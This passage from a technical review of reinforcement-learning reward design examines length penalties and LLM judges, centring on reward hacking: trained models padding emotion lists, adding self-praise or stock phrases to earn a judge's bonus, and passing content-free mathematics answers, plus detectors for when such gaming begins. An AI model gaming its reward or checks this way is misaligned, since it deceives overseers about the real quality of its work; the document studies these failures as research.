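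Mule and colleagues trained a version of their model to output only the label, by imitating labelled examples instead of by reinforcement learning. It reached 77.1% accuracy, against 72.7% for the model prone to 9-token outputs. Two other versions first learned from 170 idea pairs with explanations taken from papers. One went on to write coherent reasoning. The other came to make superficial remarks, such as preferring an idea because it was "more recent" when neither description had a date. The quality of this visible reasoning was a poor predictor of accuracy. Both versions scored 71.35%, and on a test set from another research group, the model with the superficial remarks scored 67.5%, the one with coherent reasoning 61.8%, and the label-only model 63.4%.

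The Netflix study lacks the corresponding comparison. Its best score, 0.851, comes from a model trained on the labels, while its score without reasoning, 0.748, comes from an untrained one. Dong and colleagues evidently also trained a version without reasoning, because they write that it improved faster than the version with reasoning, but they do not report its final score. If it also reached about 0.85, the 980 tokens would bring no benefit, and a reward that reduced their number would be working as intended.

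Netflix's data is proprietary, so other researchers cannot run this comparison on it. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the absolute scores reflect a single company's rubrics.

### Personas and the meaning of a correct label

Dong and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining error comes from reasoning in the wrong style. They had the general-purpose proprietary model judge the same items while impersonating each of 1,500 personas. On one of the two sensitivity tasks, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best. On title quality, it ranged from roughly 0.33 to 0.65.

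The paper proposes training a model on reasoning from many personas, then using reinforcement learning to teach it which persona to adopt for each query. Nobody has built or tested this system, and the spread of scores is weak evidence of how well it would work. The best of 1,500 scores would look good even if all the personas were equally accurate, because some would match the labels by luck. The paper does not specify which sensitivity task the 0.792 came from. If it was query sensitivity, the best persona did worse than the same model without any persona or reasoning, which scored 0.901. If it was response sensitivity, the best persona did much better than the plain model, which scored 0.622.

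A persona scores well when it agrees with Netflix's annotators, though other people might have labelled the items differently. Dong and colleagues write that disagreement between annotators is itself informative, but their reward treats a single verdict per item as correct. They do not report how often the annotators agreed or how disagreements were resolved into one label.

Disagreement between annotators limits the score any model can reach. Suppose annotators are unanimous on four fifths of the queries and split 60–40 on the rest, and each query is labelled by one of them. A model that always gave the majority answer would match only 92% of the labels (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60). Qwen's best accuracy on query sensitivity was 90.6%. Without the agreement rate, readers can't tell how many of its remaining errors are mistakes and how many are defensible judgements.

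In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict such splits among annotators. They asked models what share of annotators would give a positive label to posts that might contain hate speech or certain emotions, and to pairs of chatbot responses. They compared reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models gave the better estimate in only 18% of comparisons. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

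Ordinary chat models usually gave better estimates when they reasoned step by step, so reasoning itself was not to blame. Ni and colleagues read a sample of outputs on which the two kinds of model diverged. In 85% of cases, the reasoning models' outputs treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat models' outputs took more account of differences between people. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on questions with one correct answer causes this. A yes-or-no reward such as Netflix's also allows only one correct answer, so an output that includes a 60–40 split must still pick a side and earns nothing extra for including it.

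In a composite reward, disagreement about labels would act like a grader's random errors and shrink the measured benefit of reasoning. Suppose reasoning raises a model's agreement with the majority view from 80% to 85%, and one recorded label in ten goes against the majority at random. The measured gain then falls from 0.05 to 0.04, so training would favour the quick guess if the penalty for the extra tokens were 0.045.

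## Length penalties added to stop gaming in emotion labelling and open-ended answers

Dong and colleagues rewarded longer output at Netflix to keep a model reasoning. Designers have also done the reverse and penalised length to stop a model from padding its answers. The reward still has the form of measured quality minus a price for length, but here the price corrects an error in the scorer. If a judge gives every extra token an undeserved credit of k, then

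measured quality = true quality + k × length + noise

and subtracting lambda × length removes the bias when lambda equals k. A lower lambda leaves some reward for padding. A higher one makes the reward favour answers that are too short.

### How a list of emotions gets longer

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name the emotions of a person in a video clip, with no limit on which words it uses or how many. The answer key consists of expert opinions. Four experts labelled each training clip in two rounds, and a label survived the second round if at least two of them chose it.

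Two people can describe the same feeling in different words, so the metric merges words before it compares the model's list with the experts':

1. It reduces word forms to a base form, so "happier" becomes "happy".
2. It replaces synonyms with a single word, so "joyful" also becomes "happy".
3. It looks up each word on an emotion wheel, a diagram with broad emotions in the centre and finer ones around them, and replaces the fine emotion with the broad one.
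4. It deletes duplicates and calculates the F1 score of the model's emotion groups against the experts' groups.

Researchers disagree about the right wheel, so the metric repeats this with five wheels and averages the results.

When Lian and colleagues used this metric as the reward in GRPO, the model began to list many emotion words. They explain that synonyms do not affect the score, while more words raise the chance of a match. The long lists took more time to produce and were harder to read, but the metric does not measure time or readability.

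Precision penalises wrong guesses only mildly. Suppose the experts' labels fall into two groups and the model has named one of them, for an F1 of 0.67. Adding another word from the same group doesn't change the score. A word from a new group raises the score to 1 if it is right and lowers it to 0.5 if it is wrong, so adding it raises the expected score whenever it has more than a one-third chance of being right. In general, the break-even chance is half the current F1, so at a score of 0.68, adding an emotion that is 35% likely to be right still raises the expected score.

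### Three penalties that multiply the score

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties. Each leaves the score unchanged if the model lists no more words than the experts did, and otherwise multiplies it by a number below 1. In the table, m is the number of words in the experts' list and n is the number in the model's. The last three columns give the multiplier when m is 3.

| Penalty | Multiplier | 4 words | 6 words | 12 words |
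|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, strict | 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| P2, medium | m / n | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| P3, loose | log m / log n | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Even the loose penalty, P3, removes nearly all the incentive to add words. If the experts give three labels in three different groups, a three-word answer that matches two of them has an F1 of 0.67. A correct fourth word would raise this to 0.86, which P3 then cuts to 0.68. The word would therefore need about a 94% chance of being correct before adding it raised the expected score. Under P1 and P2, adding it would not raise the score even if it were certain to be correct.

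The order from strict to loose does not hold for short lists. If the experts gave a single label, log m is zero, so P3 reduces the score of any answer longer than one word to zero, while P1 and P2 only halve the score of a two-word answer. An implementation would have to handle the single-label case separately.

The paper does not explain why the penalties multiply the score, but multiplication has advantages over subtraction. As with xRouter's gated reward, a failed answer earns zero at any length, so GRPO does not train for brevity alone when every answer in a group fails. Multiplication also keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and scales the deduction to the score without a separate lambda. However, it deducts more from good answers. A multiplier of 0.5 takes 0.45 off a score of 0.9 but only 0.10 off a score of 0.2.

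### What the penalties changed

The penalty experiments used a version of the model that names emotions without reasoning first. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, 2025), an earlier account of the same work, reports that this version scored 68.39, against 66.49 for a version with written reasoning. The table gives scores on 532 test clips.

| Training | One run | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.52 | – |
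| No penalty | 68.39 | – |
| P3, loose | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 |
| P2, medium | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 |
| P1, strict | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 |

Lian and colleagues report that all three penalties stopped the overlong lists, though they give no word counts. They advise against P1 because it led to "reward degradation". They don't define the term, which presumably means the reward stalled or fell during training. The repeated runs don't show whether P2 or P3 is better.

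Reinforcement learning added 5.87 points without a penalty and 5.53 with penalty P3, so the long lists seem to have contributed little to the measured gain. Even the small drop may not be a real loss. The test uses the same metric as the reward, which is lenient towards extra words, so part of the unpenalised score of 68.39 could be credit for lucky guesses. Having people compare the long and short lists could settle this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

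GRPO may also explain why three very different penalties gave similar results. If all four answers sampled for a clip have the same F1 and differ only in how many surplus words they contain, normalisation largely cancels the effect of the penalty's strength, as it does with lambda.

The correction did not carry over to a task that needed fewer words. On four test sets where the answer is either "positive" or "negative", the trained model scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower than it had before reinforcement learning, even though its score on the video clips matched that of the run with P3. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model listing nuanced emotions when one plain word was enough. Training had compared its word count only with the experts' longer lists.

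Lian also tried a model-based judge as the reward. A second model watched the clip and compared the descriptions in pairs, and those that ranked in the top half received a reward of 1. Training on this reward alone lowered the score from 62.52 to 59.93. The judge's errors are only one possible cause, because rewarding only correct formatting also lowered the score, to 59.22.

### Tying the length of an answer to the length of the reasoning

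Open-ended questions have no expert list whose words a program could count. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) instead compared the answer with the model's own reasoning. Zero reinforcement learning trains a model directly after pretraining, without first showing it examples of good answers. They trained two Qwen3 models on about 304,000 mathematics and science problems and 36,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations. Answers to problems with an answer key earned 1 or −1. For the chatbot prompts, a reward model based on Qwen2.5-72B scored answers from −5 to 5.

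On these prompts the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. Zeng and colleagues put this down to the known preference of such reward models for longer responses. Their remedy has two parts:

- **The gap penalty** depends on the answer's length minus the reasoning's length. It is zero up to a gap of 512 tokens, falls steadily to −1 at 2,048, and stays there.
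- **The answer penalty** is zero up to 1,024 tokens, then −0.00025 × length up to 4,096 tokens, and −1 beyond that.

The reward adds the two, doubles the sum, and adds the result to the reward model's score. A 2,000-token answer after 200 tokens of reasoning loses about 2.7 points, more than a quarter of the judge's range. The model can recover 1.7 points by writing another 1,288 tokens of reasoning, or all 2.7 by cutting the answer to 712 tokens. Neither change requires better thinking, and filler counts as reasoning, as it does with the minimum lengths at Netflix.

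The penalty on an answer also stops growing once the answer passes 4,096 tokens, so a model can make it even longer without further penalty as long as the reasoning keeps pace.

Zeng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the reasoning and answers got longer together, and the answers stayed shorter than they did without it. The comparison covers only length, so it shows that the penalty controls padding, but not whether it improves the answers or the reasoning. The finished model beat Qwen3-8B-Instruct (in non-thinking mode) on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, by 61.9% to 54.6% on a measure that corrects for length. However, the two models were trained quite differently, so the penalty may not be the reason.

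Another run suggests how the penalty might fail. When the training data consisted only of chatbot prompts, both reasoning and answers grew sharply longer after about 50 steps, and the team stopped the run at around step 150. They describe this as inflated length "without substantive reasoning". The paper does not make clear whether the penalty was active in that run. If it was, the model avoided the gap penalty by padding both the reasoning and the answers. Mixing in mathematics and science problems kept the growth gradual, perhaps because padding does not make a wrong answer correct.

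### When the answers become too short

In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) report the opposite problem in a model that answers questions about images. About three quarters of their 21,192 training questions had checkable answers, and a learned reward model scored the rest. The accuracy reward rose during training, but the outputs got shorter and were often incomplete. They call this reward hacking, but their reward did not penalize length, so lucky short guesses may explain the shorter outputs, as at Netflix.

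Their penalty applies only to wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer in the same group:

penalty = shortest correct length − length of the wrong answer, up to a maximum

If the correct answers have 120 and 200 tokens, a wrong answer of 40 tokens loses reward, but one of 150 tokens does not. On open-ended questions, an answer counts as correct if the reward model scores it above a threshold. The paper's main text does not give the maximum penalty. If it is near 1 and the formula counts raw tokens, an answer that is 1 token too short loses as much reward as an answer that is 80 tokens too short.

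This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that a length term on wrong answers makes collapse more likely in mathematics, but the two settings have little in common apart from that length term.

| | Image questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers lose reward for being | too short | too long |
| Length term on correct answers | none | bonus for brevity |
| Groups with no correct answer | no reference length, so presumably no penalty | length alone determines the advantages |
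| Division by the group's standard deviation | no | yes |

The first row follows Lee and colleagues' explanation of their runs. If their code followed their printed formulas instead, both studies pushed wrong answers to be longer.

The penalty on short wrong answers kept output length stable but had mixed effects on quality. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Benchmark | Without length penalty | With length penalty |
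|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 41.88 | 44.52 |
| MathVista | 67.40 | 68.00 |
| MATH-Vision | 25.92 | 24.08 |
| MMMU | 48.00 | 47.11 |
| MMMU-Pro | 32.08 | 31.56 |
| Average | 43.06 | 43.05 |

Gulhane and Indurthi emphasise the gain on MathVerse and conclude that every part of the reward contributes to the model's reasoning. The unchanged average does not support that conclusion for the length penalty. These benchmarks also have reference answers, so they cannot show whether the open-ended descriptions became more complete.

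### One price for a bias that varies

A fixed penalty per token fits only one value of k, and k can differ between kinds of question. Suppose a judge overrates advice by 0.02 for every 100 tokens but scores factual answers correctly. If a designer sets lambda at the average, 0.01 per 100 tokens, then 500 extra tokens make a piece of advice score 0.05 too high and a factual answer score 0.05 too low.

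Even within one project, answers can be too long in one setting and too short in another. Gulhane and Indurthi found that their reward model, used alone, favoured verbose explanations over correct ones, yet they had to add a penalty on short answers. A penalty on long answers would have countered the reward model's bias but made answers shrink further. Their penalty would not prevent padding, since a wrong answer can avoid it by being longer.

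Each of the three remedies stops acting at some point, which limits how far it can overshoot. A list of emotions gains nothing from being shorter than the experts' list, an answer gains nothing once it is short enough relative to the reasoning, and a wrong answer about an image gains nothing once it is as long as the shortest correct one. The linear penalties that damaged mathematical reasoning had no stopping point, so they rewarded every token saved. Setting a stopping point requires a reference length, which experts' labels or verified answers can supply, but most subjective tasks have neither. Zeng and colleagues use the length of the model's own reasoning, which is always available, but the model can change it by writing filler.

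## How a trained model finds the flaws of an LLM judge

A length penalty can correct a judge's bias only if the designers know about the bias. Two experiments from 2026 examined which of a judge's flaws a model finds during training, and how soon. Neither included a cost term, so they concern only the quality half of a composite reward. In one, the researchers planted a bias in the judge. The other studied flaws the judges already had, but the researchers first taught the model to write the outputs that trigger them.

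### CHERRL, a judge with a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CHERRL, a training environment that scores every answer twice. One judge, the model Qwen3.5-27B, grades the answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second copy with a different prompt checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The reward combines them:

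biased score = clean score + 0.5 if the feature is present

Training uses only the biased score. CHERRL also records the clean score, so the researchers can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the feature.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (instructions with constraints) and HealthBench (medical questions). On each they tested four features: certain words, a rigid layout, polite or well-wishing phrases, and praise for the answer itself. In six of the eight settings, the reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The exceptions were well-wishing phrases on VerInstruct and the rigid layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those domains for the model to find them during training. This fits Rad and colleagues' observation that training cannot make an output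 more common if the model never produces it.

### When gaming started

Onset is the first step at which two signals, after smoothing, both reach their thresholds. The signals are the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of outputs with the feature among those with a biased score of at least 0.99. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and took the most common result. By this measure, gaming started between steps 68 and 478.

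Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means that 16% to 24% of all outputs have the feature. The bonus also lowers the clean score an answer needs to count as high-scoring from 0.99 to 0.49. Both signals can appear without a fall in the clean score, so onset marks the spread of the feature rather than the start of damage.

The table also gives each trained model's score on a benchmark close to its training tasks, either IFBench (for VerInstruct) or HealthBench itself (for the medical questions).

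| Training | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VerInstruct:** untrained model | – | – | 31.7 |
| Clean score only | – | – | 33.3 |
| Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Rigid layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| **HealthBench:** untrained model | – | – | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | – | – | 47.4 |
| Well-wishing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
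| Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

### Features that accompany good answers

Wang and colleagues call the ease with which training finds a bias its discoverability. They explain it by how often the feature accompanies good answers early in training, which the odds ratio measures. They took the outputs from the first 60 steps, before any gaming, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. Then

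odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful answers / odds of the feature among the rest

If 20% of successful answers and 30% of the others had the feature, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.43, and the odds ratio would be 0.58. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

The proposed mechanism is that training reinforces a successful answer as a whole, including features that didn't contribute to its success. A feature with a high odds ratio therefore spreads along with good answers. If the ratio is low, answers with the feature have lower clean scores, which offset part of the bonus.

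Within each set of tasks, features with higher odds ratios spread earlier. But each ordering covers only three runs, and there is one exception when the sets are combined. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and write that the relationship held throughout, but their figures contradict this. At both bonus sizes, the layout feature on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word feature on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet its onset came almost 200 steps later. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is, although Wang and colleagues say two settings showed no gaming because the features were rare.

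The size of the bonus had a clearer effect. On HealthBench, the onset for the word feature came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

### How fast gaming spreads and what it costs

Wang and colleagues define exploitability as how quickly gaming grows after onset. In five of the six runs, the feature's rate increased by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the rigid layout, which the model had trouble producing. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it produced the words every time, the well-wishing phrases and the self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, and the layout in 66%.

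A larger bonus did not make the layout spread faster. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs at all three bonus sizes. This may be partly because GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of the bonus in groups whose answers differ only in the feature, as it does with lambda.

The damage varied across biases and benchmarks. On HealthBench, training on the clean score raised the model from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The other two biases left it only slightly above 42.8. All three biased runs on VerInstruct ended below the untrained model on IFBench. A program can check whether a model followed IFBench's instructions, so those losses do not depend on a judge's opinion.

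In both sets of tasks, self-praise spread last and did the most damage. One possible reason is that self-praise was more common in poor answers, as the odds ratio shows, so other habits of poor answers may have spread with it. This is only a conjecture, because each figure comes from a single run.

A different judge may not detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model, the model trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained on the clean score. Wang and colleagues suspect that some gaming habits also raise scores from that benchmark's evaluator.

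The clean judge is also a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and "clean" means only that nobody added a bias to it. If it overrates a confident style, CHERRL counts the extra credit as quality. Two CHERRL authors graded outputs from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This figure does not separate random from systematic error. In the worked example of a biased judge and a priced path, a difference in bias of just over 0.05 was enough to reverse the ranking.

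Wang and colleagues also used the known onsets to test detectors without access to the clean score. The best was an LLM agent that compares outputs from early and late in training. Its estimates of the six onsets were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the layout run. A simpler monitor that read sampled steps one at a time raised no alarm in three of the runs. Since gaming occurred in all six runs, the test does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

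### Predicting the first flaw from exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked with flaws that the judges already had. Their judges compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Some of them accept content-free answers, which contain no solution at all. The study covers 14 patterns of this kind and predicts which one training will exploit first from its exposure:

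exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

In one run, the model first exploited the more frequent of two patterns, although the judge accepted the other at a higher rate. Each training step used 256 outputs, 8 for each of 32 problems. The model produced the more frequent pattern in 2.13% of its outputs and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3 accepted outputs per step. The judge accepted the other pattern 90% of the time, but the model produced it in only 0.59% of outputs, so its exposure was 1.4.

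The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers on its own. Lyu and colleagues found 19 among 174,760 outputs, too few for a 300-step training run to amplify. They therefore seeded the patterns by adding them to a set of 2,000 example answers, on which they trained the model before reinforcement learning. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three versions of the model so that each pattern was tested at every dose. Together, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the examples.

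The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three control runs without seeding. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test outputs that contained it, were wrong and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs, none of them a control. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The first pattern exploited was the one with the highest false-positive rate from the judge in six of these runs, and the one the model produced most often in two. In five runs, it had the highest product of the two rates without being highest on either.

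The false-positive rate is still informative. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, and a higher false-positive rate in 93.7%. Exposure is better mainly at predicting which flaw the model exploits first.

Lyu and colleagues used further runs to test predictions they had recorded before training. In six runs, they seeded only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure gave a different prediction from one of the two rates. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. In four other runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the next one in three. The pattern it wrongly predicted in the fourth passed the judge 30% of the time, hardly more than the 26% for the model's outputs in general, so the judge's acceptance gave that pattern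 little advantage.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the model trained against it would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, but the trained model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was built from was 93.3% accurate but had lower false-positive rates on the most important patterns, and it was exploited in only one run.

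Exposure predicts which flaw the model exploits first, but not which ones it exploits later. In four of the two-pattern runs, the pattern that took over first had the higher frequency but the lower acceptance rate, and in three of these the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. This happens because GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward. Once a pattern with a 61% acceptance rate fills most of a group, the mean reward is close to 0.61, so a pattern with a 90% rate scores above the mean on average. A rare pattern that the judge nearly always accepts can therefore eventually take over, provided the model still produces it occasionally.

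Exposure also cannot be used to predict when gaming will become common if the training settings change. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs on programming tasks with planted loopholes, and found that the initial rate of gaming did not determine when half of the outputs would be gaming. Moving from easy to hard problems made gaming worse, and sampling more outputs per problem made it start sooner. GRPO's formula may partly explain the effect of sampling, since the only accepted output in a group has an advantage of 2.47 when the group has 8 outputs and 3.75 when it has 16.

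### Why hard problems are more exposed

In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the model exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It did so in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on these problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The judges were no more lenient on hard problems. Early in training, they accepted 14.7% of content-free answers on both kinds.

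An accepted answer's advantage depends on how many other answers in its group the judge accepts. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.354 = 2.47. If it accepts four, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.535, so each accepted answer's advantage is 0.94. A content-free answer that passes therefore tends to be reinforced more strongly on a hard problem, where it is often the only accepted answer in its group, than on an easy one, where the judge also accepts several correct answers.

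Because rejections also count, a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other outputs. The judges that training could exploit accepted about 21% of all outputs on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. The table applies the study's formula for average advantage to two acceptance rates from its experiments.

| Pattern | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
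| Accepted 61% of the time | +0.98 | −0.06 |
| Accepted 90% of the time | +1.69 | +0.54 |

On easy problems, training would slowly suppress the pattern with the 61% rate. The pattern with the 90% rate would still grow, but only about a third as fast, so longer runs might have led to exploitation on easy problems too. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may have contributed to the contrast.

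Difficulty can increase gaming without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played three puzzle games that contained deliberate loopholes, and they used the loopholes more often at harder levels in most of the combinations tested. A simpler explanation than GRPO's advantages is that honest attempts fail more often on hard puzzles. GRPO's advantages cannot explain the result because no training was involved.

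For subjective tasks, the exposure study is evidence about a mechanism, but not about how common the problem is. The study used seeded patterns, mathematics tasks and only one small model. Its judges also had a reference answer to compare with, which a judge of stories or advice lacks.

### Flaws that nobody planted

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what a model learns from a judge's natural errors. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. With a lenient judge, the models learned to answer every question, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. One judge then accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct.

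This judge tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 such questions correctly among the 750 used for training, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. On new questions after training, the model refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it still knew most of them.

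They tested whether those few verdicts were the cause by copying another judge's rejections and changing only the 12 verdicts by hand. Llama refused 31% of the former capitals when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all 12 were. The usual measures of accuracy and abstention did not show the loss.

The judge's errors about single answers had much less effect. If a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A preference for long answers carried over in all eight runs that tested it. So the errors that spread were tied to a recognisable kind of question or form of answer. The judge's excessive doubt also led the model to give one of the shortest answers possible, even without a penalty on length.

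### What a price on length would add

The following is an inference, because neither CHERRL nor the exposure study penalized length. Content-free answers are usually also the shortest. In the exposure study, runs took 2.7 hours on average when a pattern took over and shortened the outputs, and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise. Under a reward that combined quality with a length penalty, measured quality would have risen while length fell, which is what the designers hope to see.

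Suppose an ordinary attempt has 500 tokens and lambda is 0.0002. The length penalty is then 0.1 for the ordinary attempt and almost zero for a content-free answer. The table shows the content-free answer's advantage under the additive reward, in a group with seven ordinary attempts of equal length.

| Ordinary attempts | Judge's verdict on the content-free answer | No price | With price |
|---|---|---|---|
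| All seven fail | accepts | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| All seven fail | rejects | 0 | 2.47 |
| Three succeed | accepts | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| Three succeed | rejects | −0.72 | −0.57 |

The cost penalty changes the content-free answer's advantage most when every answer in the group fails. As in the mathematics training, normalisation then turns any saving into a full-sized advantage. The untrained model in the exposure study solved 16.6% of the hard problems. If each problem had that success rate, all seven ordinary attempts would fail in 28% of groups. A content-free answer that the judge never accepts would have an average advantage across all groups of −0.34 without the penalty and +0.51 with it. Training with the penalty would therefore make such answers more common, even though an ordinary attempt earns a higher average reward (0.166 − 0.1 = 0.066, against zero).

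This would also make training more likely to find any content-free pattern that the judge sometimes accepts, because the model would produce such patterns more often. A judge with a very low false-positive rate would therefore protect less against gaming than it does when the reward has no cost term.

On a subjective task, a generic answer might be the counterpart of a content-free one. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a system that generates search queries, where a short output can mean either that the user's intent was obvious or that the model ignored the input and guessed a popular query. A plain length penalty treats both cases the same.

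A length penalty discourages exploits only if they need many tokens. If a judge gives 0.10 extra for 500 tokens of padding, any lambda (the penalty per token) above 0.0002 removes the incentive. Removing the incentive for a 40-token self-praising postscript that earns CHERRL's bonus of 0.5 would take a lambda above 0.0125, at which a 500-token answer would lose 6.25 points. Exploiting a bias towards certain words may take no extra tokens, in which case no length penalty can correct it.

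Training can also replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the score of a learned reward model minus a penalty per token. They compared three penalties, including zero, with four runs at each. As the penalty rose, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

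When the length penalty was set to zero, accuracy and confidence stayed at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models give higher scores to the more confident responses that result. Some of the lost accuracy could be an ordinary trade-off for shorter responses, but that would not explain the increased confidence. The scorer was a reward model, not an LLM judge with a rubric, and the responses still had substantial content.

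*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) used an LLM judge that compared answers without seeing the reasoning behind them. When the reward also favoured the shortest reasoning, the reasoning shrank to nothing. A one-sided length penalty preserved the quality of the answers as the judge measured it, though their true quality may still have fallen.

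## Reward designs that change how quality and cost are combined

Besides subtracting a cost penalty from the quality score, researchers have tried multiplying the score by a factor that shrinks as length increases, normalising quality and cost separately, and minimising cost while requiring a minimum level of quality. These designs change how training uses the judge's scores, but not the judge itself. Most of the evidence for them comes from tasks with answer keys.

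### GR3 and multiplicative rescaling

xRouter's gate and the correct-only length bonuses need a verdict of success or failure, which graded scores don't supply. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, wanted the same protection for graded scores. Their method, GR3, divides each output's score by a number that grows with its length:

reward = score / (1 + α × length / mean length in the group)

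The constant α sets how strongly length reduces the reward. Under rescaling, a score of zero stays at zero whatever the length, and a high score loses more to length than a low one. Under subtraction, a model can always raise its reward by shortening its answers, even if their quality doesn't improve. In mathematics training by Li and colleagues, answers quickly got shorter and the task reward fell under subtraction at every penalty weight they tried, while the task reward kept rising under rescaling.

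Suppose a judge scores a 100-token answer 0.4 and a 900-token answer 0.6. Their mean length is 500 tokens, so the penalty in the table is the amount subtracted from an answer's score per 500 tokens.

| Rule | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, price 0.2 | **0.36** | 0.24 |
| Subtraction, price 0.1 | 0.38 | **0.42** |
| Rescaling, α = 0.2 | 0.38 | **0.44** |
| Rescaling, α = 0.2, short answer overrated at 0.55 | **0.53** | 0.44 |

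At the same nominal strength of 0.2, rescaling ranks the better answer higher and subtraction ranks it lower. This is partly because rescaling applies a smaller penalty. For small α, it takes off roughly α × score × relative length, so at scores around 0.5 it is about equivalent to subtraction at a strength of 0.1, which also favours the better answer. The two rules differ more when scores are low. If the scores were 0.04 and 0.06, subtraction at 0.1 would reduce them to 0.02 and −0.12, but rescaling would still put the better answer ahead.

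In the last row, the judge overrates the short answer by 0.15, so that answer ranks first again. An overrating of about 0.06 would have been enough.

### Negative, inflated and tied scores

Rescaling works badly with negative scores, because longer answers have their scores divided by a larger number, which brings a negative score closer to zero. If both answers in the example scored −1, the short one would get −0.96 and the long one −0.74, so training would favour padding when an answer is bad. Several rewards can go below zero, including the one Zeng and colleagues used for chatbot answers.

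Li and colleagues write that their rule extends to arbitrary reward scales, but their analysis assumes scores between 0 and 1. In their chat experiments, they keep scores in that range by subtracting the reward model's score for a reference answer from its score for the answer being judged, then passing the difference through a sigmoid, a function whose values lie between 0 and 1. Other users would need a similar conversion.

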